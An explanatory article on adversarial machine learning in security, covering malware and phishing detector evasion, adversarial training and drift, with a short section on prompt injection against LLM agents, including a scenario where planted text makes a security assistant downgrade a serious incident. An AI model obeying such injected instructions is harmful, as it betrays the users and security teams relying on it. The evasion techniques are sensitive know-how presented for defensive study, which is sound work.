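# Vulnerabilities of AI systems and what their study contributes to cybersecurity

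## What a machine-learning system is and how it can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. It matters to cybersecurity because security products use machine learning to detect malicious files, messages and network traffic, and because more and more ordinary software includes it. A weakness in a machine-learning component can therefore make the whole product less secure. Attackers can alter a malicious file until a detector accepts it, much as spammers have long reworded messages to get past email filters. They can also plant false examples in the data from which a system learns, copy a system by querying it and using its answers, or hide commands in a web page that an AI assistant will read.

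A machine-learning system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the program's answers fit a body of data. Developers write the rules of a conventional program themselves, but for a model they write the training procedure and supply the examples. The resulting rules are contained in the parameters, usually in a form that nobody can simply read.

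### One detector, from training to alarm

A detector, such as one for malware, is a model that scores a file, message or network flow and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides data on 1.1 million Windows program files and a simple detector for other researchers to beat.

Their detector uses measurements that software can take of a file without running it: its size, how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, which Windows functions it imports, how random its contents look, and how many web addresses appear in it. Each file becomes a list of 2,351 numbers. Researchers call the space of such lists the feature space. The files themselves belong to the problem space, where an attacker has to work because the numbers change only when the file does.

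Anderson and Roth trained the model on 600,000 labelled files, half malicious and half harmless. The training procedure built 100 decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers (is the file larger than a certain size? does this part of it look random?), and each path through it ends in a small increase or decrease in the score. The procedure fits each new tree to the errors remaining after the earlier ones. The resulting model has fewer than 10,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

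In use, the model gives each new file one score, and the detector compares that score with the threshold, which people choose. With the threshold at 0.871, Anderson and Roth caught about 93% of the malicious test files and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless ones, a share called the false positive rate. When they changed the threshold to allow a false positive rate of up to 1%, the same model caught more than 98% of the malicious files.

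Anderson and Roth admit that these files were fairly easy to classify, because they counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, built a harder and more recent collection of 3.2 million files that also includes Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. Their detector, trained on 52 weeks of files, caught 94.48% of the malicious files from the following 12 weeks at a 1% false positive rate.

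The labels again came from antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as harmless if none flagged it in a new scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. This method is practical at such a scale, but malware that every product still misses in that scan is labeled "harmless" in the training data.

Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first. They mixed these with the 303,000 harmless test files and measured how well the detector ranked malicious files above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.57, compared with above 0.99 on the ordinary test. Part of that drop occurs because the measure falls whenever malicious files are rare in the mix. But the detector scored 0.90 on 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data, even though these were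 rarer still among the same harmless files. Files that get past existing products, whether by design or by luck, therefore seem harder to detect than files from unfamiliar families.

### Why one per cent is too many

A detector with a 1% false positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms when few files are malicious. If a company scans 1,000,000 files and 1,000 of them are malicious, the detector wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless files. If it catches 94.48% of the malicious files, it also raises about 945 true alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

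The general rule is Bayes' theorem. Write *p* for the share of items that are malicious, *d* for the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* for the false positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is very small, 1 − *p* is nearly 1, and *f* has to be about as small as *p* before an alarm has a reasonable chance of being correct. Improving *d* hardly helps. In the example above, even a detector with *d* = 1 and the same 1% false-alarm rate would be wrong in about nine alarms out of ten.

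Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for systems that monitor computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so *p* is 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusive record and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, that share falls to 58%. If it catches them all but has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, and Axelsson expected the operator to learn to ignore the alarms altogether. He assumed the site and its numbers and did not test how operators respond, but the arithmetic holds wherever attacks are rare among harmless events.

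Joyce and colleagues note that many malware-detection tasks need false positive rates below 0.1%. This gives attackers some room, because a malicious file does not have to look harmless to evade detection. With the threshold at 0.871, a score of 0.87 is low enough.

### Language models and agents

A detector returns a score or a label. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call such systems predictive and distinguish them from generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in March 2025.

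The generative system that matters most here is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text in response to text. A company that builds a product on an LLM usually steers the model with written instructions, and the product then adds the user's request and perhaps some documents. The LLM receives all of this as one stream. Nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from material that the LLM should only read, so an attacker can put instructions in that material. This attack is called prompt injection. It is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in content that the LLM reads on someone else's behalf. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

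An agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it act, such as email or a command line. The software around the LLM repeatedly sends it a prompt, reads from the reply which tool to use and with what inputs, runs the tool, and adds the result to the next prompt. A misled agent may therefore forward the user's mail or run a program, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

### Sorting the attacks

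Security engineers traditionally classify harm by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can access it. Integrity means that data and behaviour remain as their owners intend. Availability means that the system works when legitimate users need it. These three categories, plus one more, cover the main attacks on AI.

| Attack | What the attacker does | When | What suffers |
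|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input so that the model misjudges it | Use | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data to change what the model learns | Training | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor | Plants behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present | Training, then use | Mainly integrity |
| Model extraction | Rebuilds a model, or a working copy, from its answers | Use | Confidentiality |
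| Membership inference and data reconstruction | Works out whether a record was in the training data, or what it contained | Use | Confidentiality |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that cost the model excessive time or power | Use | Availability |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in content that an LLM reads | Use | All three |
| Jailbreak | Words a request so that a generative system breaks its own restrictions | Use | Misuse |

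Poisoning appears under two headings because attackers can have different aims. An attacker may want one piece of malware to go undetected, which is a breach of integrity, or may want to damage the model so badly that its owner has to switch it off. Indirect prompt injection can make an LLM leak a private document, falsify a summary or work on an endless task.

NIST adds misuse to the traditional categories of attack. In misuse, the attacker is often an ordinary user trying to get output that the system's owner has forbidden. NIST also uses "privacy" where security engineers traditionally say "confidentiality", and the term covers the model's secrets as well as those of the people in its training data. The index of attacks has a further heading for supply-chain attacks, such as a supplier's tampered model, although this heading describes how an attacker gets in more than the kind of harm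 done.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and what the attacker wants, knows and can control. The last three make up a threat model. A claim that a detector is "secure" means little unless it specifies a threat model.

Control can mean the ability to insert training examples, choose their labels, alter the model's parameters or the training software's source code, change inputs at the time of use, or only send queries and read the answers. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds control over outside resources, such as a web page that an LLM will later retrieve. A backdoor in a detector typically requires two of these abilities, because the attacker must put the trigger in the training data and later in the malicious file.

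Attackers' knowledge of a system ranges from full to almost none. Anyone can download the EMBER detector and inspect every parameter, so an attacker can mount a white-box attack on it, with full knowledge of the model. Someone who can only submit files to a commercial product and see the verdicts is limited to a black-box attack. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which measurements the detector takes but not its parameters. According to the taxonomy, black-box attacks are the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system fares in the worst case, which includes an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. A black-box attacker who succeeds at model extraction gets a copy of the model to study, and so gains much of what a white-box attacker has.

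The taxonomy leaves out conventional attacks on the servers and software around a model, which NIST treats as ordinary cybersecurity. It also covers agents only briefly, describing security research on them as still in its early stages as of March 2025.

### Coded and learned weaknesses

If a program copies a user's text into a fixed space in memory without checking its length, an attacker can send too much text and overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. The error is in identifiable lines of code, so a developer can add the missing check, and other developers can confirm from the code that long text can no longer overflow the space.

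A malicious file might score 0.6 in the EMBER detector, well under the threshold, even though no line of the detector's code is wrong. The score comes from 100 trees together, and the same trees score every other file. The developer can block that one file by its digital fingerprint, but only until the attacker changes a single byte. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 catches the file but causes more false alarms. Retraining with the file correctly labelled will probably help, but it also changes the scores of other files in ways that only testing will show, and it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch the attacker's next variant. None of these is a patch in the way that the length check is. The same difficulty arises in an LLM, where it extends over billions of parameters.

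Developers specify a conventional program's behaviour in explicit instructions, while a model's behaviour comes from a learned mapping that nobody can specify exhaustively (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, 2026). This makes models harder to inspect. An organisation that adopts open-source software can often audit the code but, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, it may have no comparable way to audit a model's parameters for a planted flaw. They add that cryptography often rests on algorithms with formal security proofs under stated conditions, while widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs. Most machine-learning defences are used because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

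The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because some conventional flaws run through a whole design and are hard to fix quickly. Ordinary code can also often limit the damage from a learned weakness that it cannot remove. If an agent has no permission to send email, an injected instruction to send email fails even if the LLM remains vulnerable to injection. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems this way, on the assumption that the model can and will produce malicious output when attackers reach it.

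### Four routes from attack research to better security

An attack published in a research paper protects nobody by itself. It can help cybersecurity by four routes, and they call for different evidence.

The most direct contribution of this research to cybersecurity is to repair defences that already rely on AI. Researchers who know how malware evades a detector can train a more robust one or choose measurements that are harder to manipulate. The repair succeeds if the new detector catches more malware at a false positive rate its users can accept.

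Research can also secure software that has AI as one component, such as an email assistant or a coding tool. Much of the gain may come from the design around the model, including permissions and the separation of trusted and untrusted material, and less from the model itself.

Attackers use AI too, and their models have the same kinds of weakness. A defender could therefore use prompt injection, which is otherwise a threat, to protect a system by planting text that misleads an intruder's agent or makes it waste time and money.

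The remaining route is to improve how people test defences and report flaws. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an AI assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security team. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant marks a serious incident as minor. The attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server, so a conventional penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, could record no compromise. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose counting a system as penetrated whenever an attacker can feasibly make it behave in a way that defeats its purpose, under a stated threat model. The scenario is invented, and the paper offers a proposal without an experiment. Adopting the proposal would affect what a useful report has to include. The same attack on an LLM may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so the report has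 to give the attack success rate and the test conditions. Official vulnerability records developed around coding errors and were not designed to hold these details.

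## Changing an input so that a detector misses it

In evasion, the attacker changes the file, message or web page that the model will score, but not the model itself. Researchers call the result an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model err.

The change needs some limit. A spammer can always get past a filter by sending a perfectly ordinary letter, but the letter no longer sells anything. The attacker wants the lowest score available among the changes that keep the attack useful, which makes evasion an optimisation problem. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general formulation. For a detector with a single score, it comes down to this:

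minimise *s*(*x* + *δ*), where *δ* is a permitted change

Here *x* is the list of numbers in the model's input, *δ* is the amount the attacker adds to each number, and *s* is the score. The attack works if the new score is no longer above the threshold. Which changes are permitted depends on the type of input. In an image, each pixel value has to stay between 0 and 255, and researchers usually also cap the change so that the picture looks the same. In a program, an attacker can often add a call to a system function but cannot remove the calls the malware needs.

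### Outweighing the evidence

The simplest detectors are linear. They give each feature a weight, positive if it is more common in malicious files and negative if it is more common in harmless ones, and they add up the weights of the features present. Suppose that such a detector scores a file 2.5 and flags anything above 0. Each harmless-looking feature that the attacker adds contributes −0.5, so after *n* additions:

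score = 2.5 − 0.5*n*

Five additions bring the score to 0, which the detector no longer flags. A sixth brings it to −0.5 and gives the attacker some margin. The file still has all its suspicious features, and the detector still counts them in full, but the six additions outweigh them.

Many neural networks have the same weakness. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that when a common kind of network reads a list of features, its first layer also adds up a contribution from each feature present. Harmless additions can therefore cancel malicious evidence there too. Decision trees test features one at a time rather than adding them together, but attackers can evade them as well.

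### Good words in spam

Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words when Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well the trick worked. They trained two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. The two methods arrive at their weights differently, but both produce a linear detector. In naive Bayes, the weight of a word is

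log( share of spam containing the word / share of legitimate mail containing it )

so a word five times as common in legitimate mail gets a weight of about −1.6. Lowd and Meek set the threshold so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. On that scale, any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

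The length of the list depends heavily on how the spammer chooses the words.

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the message look worse | Makes the message look worse |
| The most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
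| By sending test messages through the filter | 30 | 30 |

The ranges reflect different collections of English text, from 1987 news reports to 1992 online discussions. Lowd and Meek estimated the figures for guesswork from the weight of a typical word on each list. Random words backfired because spammers had already added them to so many messages that an arbitrary dictionary word had become a sign of spam.

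Test messages help so much because they let the spammer find the filter's boundary between legitimate mail and spam. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and replaces its words, one at a time, with words from a spam message until the filter marks the message as spam. The message is now only just over the boundary, so if adding a single dictionary word gets it accepted, that word is a good one. The spammer can repeat the test with the rest of the dictionary. This good-word attack requires only an email account behind the filter. Earlier theory had assumed that attackers knew the classifier perfectly, which Lowd and Meek (2005) called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*.

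The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so one well-chosen feature could lower a message's spam score by more than half the amount needed to evade the filter. Naive Bayes, however, was somewhat easier to beat by guesswork. The filters' accuracy on ordinary mail was a poor guide to how vulnerable they were to either method.

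### Following the gradient

Testing one word at a time works well when each word counts separately. Many models combine features in more complicated ways, but an attacker who knows the model can use its gradient. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, that show how a small change to that number would affect the score. In a linear detector the slopes are the weights, but in a neural network they vary with the input, so the attacker makes a small change to the input that lowers the score, recalculates the slopes and repeats the process.

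Biggio, Corona and colleagues used a simple method of this kind against classifiers in security applications, as described in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), work first presented in 2013. The steps may lead to an input unlike any real example, so a variant of their attack, which they called mimicry, adds a penalty for moving into regions where training examples are rare.

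Research on images soon brought the subject much wider attention. Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) made image classifiers fail with changes too small for people to see, early work to which Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace the idea of adversarial examples. A model might label a slightly altered picture of a Persian cat as a lionfish. Goodfellow and his co-authors gave a particularly quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

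*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

The original input is *x* and the altered one is *x*′. *L* is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase it. ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives a slope for each number in the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1, −1 or 0. *ε* (epsilon) is a small number that the attacker chooses. Each number in the input moves by *ε* in the direction that increases the loss, or stays the same if its slope is 0, so no number changes by more than *ε*.

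The linear detector shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose its score of 2.5 depends on 1,000 numbers, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Because the correct answer is "malicious", the loss rises as the score falls, so the method lowers each number with a positive weight and raises each number with a negative one. With *ε* = 0.06, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 3, from 2.5 to −0.5. The six added features lowered the score by the same amount, but here no number changes by more than 0.06.

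The formula is much less useful against a detector like the one that Anderson and Roth built for EMBER. That detector's score comes from decision trees and changes only when an input value crosses a cut-off, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and the attacker can't use it to choose which way to change the input. A file also either imports a Windows function or doesn't, so the attacker can't change that input by a small amount such as 0.06.

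### Why a program is not an image

An image is already a list of numbers, so an attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and still have a valid image. With a program, the attacker has to work back from the numbers the detector uses (the feature space) to a real file (the problem space). Many different files can share the same features, and some lists of features correspond to no working file. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

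They set out four constraints that an attack in the problem space should respect:

- **Available transformations.** These are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. An attacker may be able to add code, for example, but not delete it safely.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on tests.
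- **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the result should believe that it is genuine.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The alteration has to survive whatever the defender does to the file before scoring it. Some early attacks on Android detectors added permissions that the app never used, and a defender can simply strip those out.

In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), Ling, Wu and colleagues require an altered file to keep a valid format, to run and to remain malicious. A Windows program begins with a header that tells the system how to load it into memory. Sections of code and data follow, and the file may end with further bytes that Windows never loads. An attacker can usually add bytes at the end without affecting how the program runs, but doing so changes the file size and byte counts that a detector may measure. Editing the header is riskier because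 it includes the address at which the code starts, and a wrong address can stop the program from working.

Edits to a program also tend to change more than the attacker intended. To add one function call, the attacker may have to supply valid parameters and import the code it depends on, which add further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as *η*. The altered file then has the features *x* + *δ* + *η* instead of the intended *x* + *δ*. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance, which is a reason to aim beyond the threshold. In the linear example, the sixth addition leaves room for side effects that raise the score by up to 0.5.

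Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to the numbers fools the model, no permitted change to the file will either. But if a change to the numbers does fool the model, a file that fools it is guaranteed to exist only under a strong extra condition, such as the attacker being able to produce every permitted change exactly, as with pixels. A test that alters only the numbers can therefore overstate the danger, so Herzog and colleagues treat such attacks as a theoretical upper bound. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, many papers on malware evasion had altered only the numbers.

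Their own attack produces working Android apps. Its target, DREBIN, is a linear detector that records whether an app contains particular features, such as permissions, web addresses and components. The attacker picks a feature that DREBIN associates with harmless apps and finds a harmless app that has it. A program then extracts the code behind the feature, along with the functions it calls and the statements that prepare its inputs, and inserts it all into the malware. Because the attack only adds code, the malicious functions stay in place.

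Pierazzi and colleagues worked with about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and generating an evasive app took only minutes on average. Herzog and colleagues report that the method produced an evasive version of every malware sample in all four configurations tested. The targets included a hardened DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. These experiments show a worst case, because the attacker knew everything about the detector. But they also show that the difficulty of turning numbers back into a working program is not enough to protect a detector.

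### Limits on altering network traffic

Pierazzi and colleagues list network intrusion detection among the fields where researchers have tried problem-space attacks, and their four constraints fit it well. A network detector typically scores a flow, which is the series of packets that two machines exchange. Its features may include the flow's duration, the number of packets, the bytes sent in each direction and the gaps between packets.

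These numbers depend on one another. A flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. An attacker working in the feature space might raise the number of packets to 20 and leave the other two unchanged, but no such flow can exist, because 20 packets averaging 500 bytes make 10,000 bytes. The attacker must also raise the total or lower the average, and either change may move the score in the wrong direction.

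The edits an attacker can make also depend on who controls the two machines. Someone attacking a web server can pad requests, pause between packets or send extra ones, but the server generates its own replies. An attacker whose malware reports to the attacker's own server has more freedom, because the attacker controls both machines.

The receiving machine must still be able to process the traffic after the attacker changes it. TCP, the protocol behind much web and email traffic, opens each connection with a fixed exchange, numbers the bytes so that the receiver can put them in order, and attaches a checksum to each packet. The receiver discards any packet whose checksum is wrong. Firewalls may also reassemble or drop oddly split packets before they reach the detector, which is a form of preprocessing for network traffic.

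Some changes are technically easy but make the attack less useful. A program that guesses 100 passwords a second could slow to one guess a minute to look more like a forgetful user. The protocol allows this, but the same number of guesses would take 6,000 times as long.

### Attacks on products in use

Google's Chrome browser includes a phishing detector that runs on the user's own computer, so anyone who installs Chrome also gets a copy of the model. Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered this detector in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016). It was a logistic regression model, a linear detector whose final step converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. It had 2,130 scoring rules and a threshold of 0.5.

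Google had disguised the model's 1,009 features with a hash function, which turns text into a code that nobody can directly reverse. Liang and colleagues identified 815 of the features by running large collections of text through the same function and looking for matching codes. This gave them 84.8% of the scoring rules in full.

They then collected 100 recent phishing pages and added features that the model associated with legitimate pages. All 100 got past the detector. Adding structural features alone was enough, and took 2.2 additions per page on average and never more than six. Six added terms cut the score of one page, an imitation of a bank's login page, from 0.9986 to 0.2784. The total that the model computes before its final step fell from about 6.6 to about −1.0, or 1.25 per term, so the attack closely follows the linear example. An attacker can hide added words from the victim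 by making them the same colour as the background.

Removing incriminating features also made the detector miss all 100 pages. On the imitation bank page, small edits to four terms, such as changing a singular to a plural, lowered the score to 0.4591.

Chrome treated a page below the threshold as legitimate and didn't ask Google's servers to examine it further. Pourmohamad et al. (2024) found that the results of Chrome's detector also feed the Safe Browsing blocklist, which protects most mainstream browsers. A page that evades the detector therefore doesn't reach the blocklist by this route either.

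Google later added a second model that uses a screenshot of the page. Chrome shrinks the screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and passes it to the model, a convolutional neural network, which is a type designed for images. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, published in 2023 by Miao, Feng and colleagues, describes an attack that defeated this model too. The researchers copied the model from the browser's memory and rebuilt it so that it could compute gradients, which the slimmed-down version in Chrome could not do. They then altered the small screenshot, changing pixels that mattered to the model but that a person was unlikely to notice, until the model no longer flagged it. To turn the result into a real page, they searched for a full-size picture that would shrink to the altered screenshot and built a working page to match that picture.

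The image model had caught 135 phishing pages, but it missed all of them once they were altered in this way. Miao and colleagues judged that ordinary users would have trouble noticing the changes. Chrome still ran the older logistic regression model alongside the image model, and the 2016 technique still worked against the older one. With fairly light defences, the image model again caught most of the altered pages.

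Attackers can also evade a detector without access to its model. PDFRATE was a deployed system that scored PDF files for signs of malware. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, trained an imitation of it on public data and used the imitation to work out what dummy content to insert into malicious PDFs. According to Herzog and colleagues, PDFRATE's scores fell from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

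In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber described a similar bypass of an antivirus product from Cylance, which built its detection around machine learning. Appending text strings from a video game to a malicious file could make the file appear safe enough for the product to let it through.

Weaker attacks have had less effect. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, tested easy, realistic changes on a range of machine-learning phishing detectors. Detection typically worsened by 3% to 10%, and the most realistic changes had no statistically significant effect on some detectors. A loss of that size still helps someone who sends phishing links in bulk, but it is far less than researchers achieved with copies of Chrome's models, which they evaded completely.

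### A test on current antivirus engines

A commercial antivirus product often combines a model with other checks, so an attack that succeeds against a research detector may not work against the product. Košťál and Jureček (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They used five programs that alter Windows malware automatically. Between them, the programs append harmless content, rename sections, add imports, remove digital signatures and compress files. Several test each altered file on a model and use the model's output to choose the next edit. For every original file, Košťál and Jureček kept the altered version that scored best against a 2018 version of the EMBER detector, with some preference for files that hadn't grown much.

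EMBER had flagged 18,750 of the original files in one collection of malware, and 18,441 of these (98.4%) escaped detection after they were altered. In the other collection, 92.2% escaped. But EMBER had flagged only 42.1% of the first collection's unaltered files, so it was already an easy target. The newer EMBER2024 detector flagged 97.6% of the same unaltered files, and the programs had little success against it.

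Košťál and Jureček also submitted files to VirusTotal, a service that ran each one through 70 antivirus engines. They looked separately at ten leading products, chosen from the top-rated ones in a recent laboratory test. Most of the ten resisted well, though a few were less resilient. Some of the other engines often missed altered files. Košťál and Jureček withheld the vendors' names, so customers can't use the results to choose a product.

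The programs trained against EMBER did worse against commercial engines than those trained against other models. Košťál and Jureček cite earlier tests of one of the five programs, AMG, that showed an even sharper contrast. After training against EMBER, AMG evaded that detector 53.84% of the time but commercial engines only 2.31% of the time on average. When it chose its edits at random, it evaded the commercial engines 11.65% of the time, so much of what it had learned was apparently specific to EMBER.

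Edits designed to evade one model can even make a file easier for another to detect. In the first collection, EMBER flagged 3,001 altered files whose originals it had missed. Nearly all of them had been altered by a program trained against a different model.

The leading products may have done well in Košťál and Jureček's test because none of the five programs was tuned against a commercial engine. MalwareTotal is one of the five, and its developers claim evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products. An attacker who can buy a product and test files on it in private could evade it much more often than the programs did in this test.

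Other features of the test could make the engines look worse than they are. Vendors may use different settings on VirusTotal than in the products they sell, for instance by leaving out a cloud service that runs suspicious files and monitors their behaviour. One program also made files in the second collection more than eleven times as large on average, which might itself arouse suspicion. Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still ran. The programs are designed to preserve each file's behaviour, but faults in the editing tools sometimes break files. A broken file can't harm anyone, so an engine that doesn't flag it hasn't missed an attack.

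## Detectors built to withstand altered inputs

Vendors have to expect that some attackers will test their malware against a product before releasing it. Researchers have therefore tried to build detectors that still recognise malware after a knowledgeable attacker has altered it. They can add evasive files to the training data, have the detector classify many altered or partial copies of a file and use the most common result, or restrict its calculations so that adding content to a file never lowers its malware score. All of these methods reduce accuracy on unaltered files or require more computing time.

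### Training on evasive files

In adversarial training, the developer trains a detector, attacks it, adds the files that evaded it to the training data, labeled "malicious", and trains it again. The new detector usually has other weak points, so the developer repeats the cycle.

In the linear example, adding six harmless-looking features worth −0.5 each lowered a file's score from 2.5 to −0.5. If the training data contains many malicious files with those features, the features no longer indicate that a file is harmless, and training moves their weights towards zero. With weights of −0.1, the six additions would lower the score only to 1.9. The attacker would then look for other features with strongly negative weights, and the next round of training would have to reduce those weights too.

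The general objective has a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

min over *φ* of E[ max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the detector and *φ* its parameters, *x* is a training file and *y* its correct label. Δ(*x*) is the set of versions of the file that an attacker could produce with permitted changes. *L* is the loss, as in the fast gradient sign method, and E is the average over the training data. The inner step finds the version of each file with the highest loss. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on those versions.

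Nobody can search all of Δ(*x*) for a real program, so developers use whatever versions an attack program finds. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) showed on seven Android detectors that the choice of attack program matters a great deal. They compared two programs that add code fragments from harmless apps to malware. The first, by Pierazzi and colleagues, always adds the fragment that lowers the score most. The second, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning. It tries fragments, receives a reward when the score falls, and gradually learns a policy for choosing the next fragment.

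McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors over 15 rounds with one program or the other. They then attacked the hardened detectors with both programs, giving the attacker full knowledge of the detector.

| Program used for hardening | Success rate of REPLICANT | Success rate of Pierazzi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues' method | 62.4% | 35.6% |

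On average, hardening detectors with REPLICANT protected them better than hardening them with the older method, even against the older method's own attacks. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the older method keeps reusing a small group of fragments, while a policy that is still learning tries many combinations. However, one neural network hardened with REPLICANT still missed 51.2% of the malware altered by the older method.

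Hardening also made the detectors less accurate on unaltered apps. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the detection rate *d* with the share of alarms that are real, *r*:

F1 = 2*dr* / (*d* + *r*)

The average F1 score in the first month of testing fell from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100 after hardening with REPLICANT. One linear detector's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

### Attacks that the training left out

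Adversarial training doesn't guarantee protection against changes the developer didn't anticipate. McFadden and colleagues tested this by hardening detectors with only half of the code fragments in their study. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. The fragments all came from ordinary, harmless apps, so a real attacker could easily collect new ones.

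Resistance to one kind of attack may also be useless against another. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested two attacks on a Windows malware detector that converts each file into a picture and passes it to a neural network. The first, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters only the picture, repeating small steps like those of the fast gradient sign method while limiting the total change to each pixel. The second, MalGuise, alters the program itself by rerouting function calls through added code that doesn't affect what the program does.

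PGD evaded the undefended detector every time, and MalGuise evaded it 13% of the time. MalGuise did much better when Li and colleagues tried it on MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, succeeding more than 90% of the time.

Training detectors against PGD reduced that attack's success rate to as little as 3.2%, and training them against MalGuise reduced MalGuise's to 5.1% or less. But PGD still succeeded every time against the detectors trained against MalGuise, and training detectors against PGD did not consistently protect them against MalGuise.

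Even a stronger version of the same attack could undo the benefit. Li and colleagues trained some detectors against PGD with a limit of 2 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale of 255, and attacked them with a limit of 8. At a 2% false positive rate, the attack succeeded against the most robust of these detectors 70% of the time on average. When they trained the same type of detector with a limit of 8, the figure was 9%.

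Training time varied widely. Without any defence, each monthly update of the detector took 0.24 hours. Training against PGD took 3 to 4.5 times as long. MalGuise training that altered only the newest malware took 3.2 times as long and reduced detection of unaltered malware by at most 4%. Altering the older malware as well took 76.8 times as long, or 18.4 hours, even with 30 processes running in parallel. This extra training may make the detector worse overall, since it lowered MalGuise's success rate only from 5.1% to 3.2%, while detection of unaltered malware fell by 32% to 44%.

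### Keeping up with new malware

Li and colleagues updated their detector every month because of concept drift, a change over time in a model's input data that makes the model less accurate. In malware detection, drift occurs as malware authors write new programs and harmless software changes. In the Windows collection that Li and colleagues used, 27% to 50% of the malware families in a given month had not appeared in the month before.

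A common response is active learning. Each month, analysts label the files that the detector classified with the least confidence, and the developer uses them to update the model. This reduces the amount of labelling, but the new examples are ordinary files, not versions altered to evade the detector. An update can therefore weaken the robustness gained from adversarial training.

McFadden and colleagues measured this over three years, with 400 newly labelled apps a month. The attack success rates are for an attacker who had full access to the detector when preparing the attack.

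| How the detector was maintained | F1 over time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
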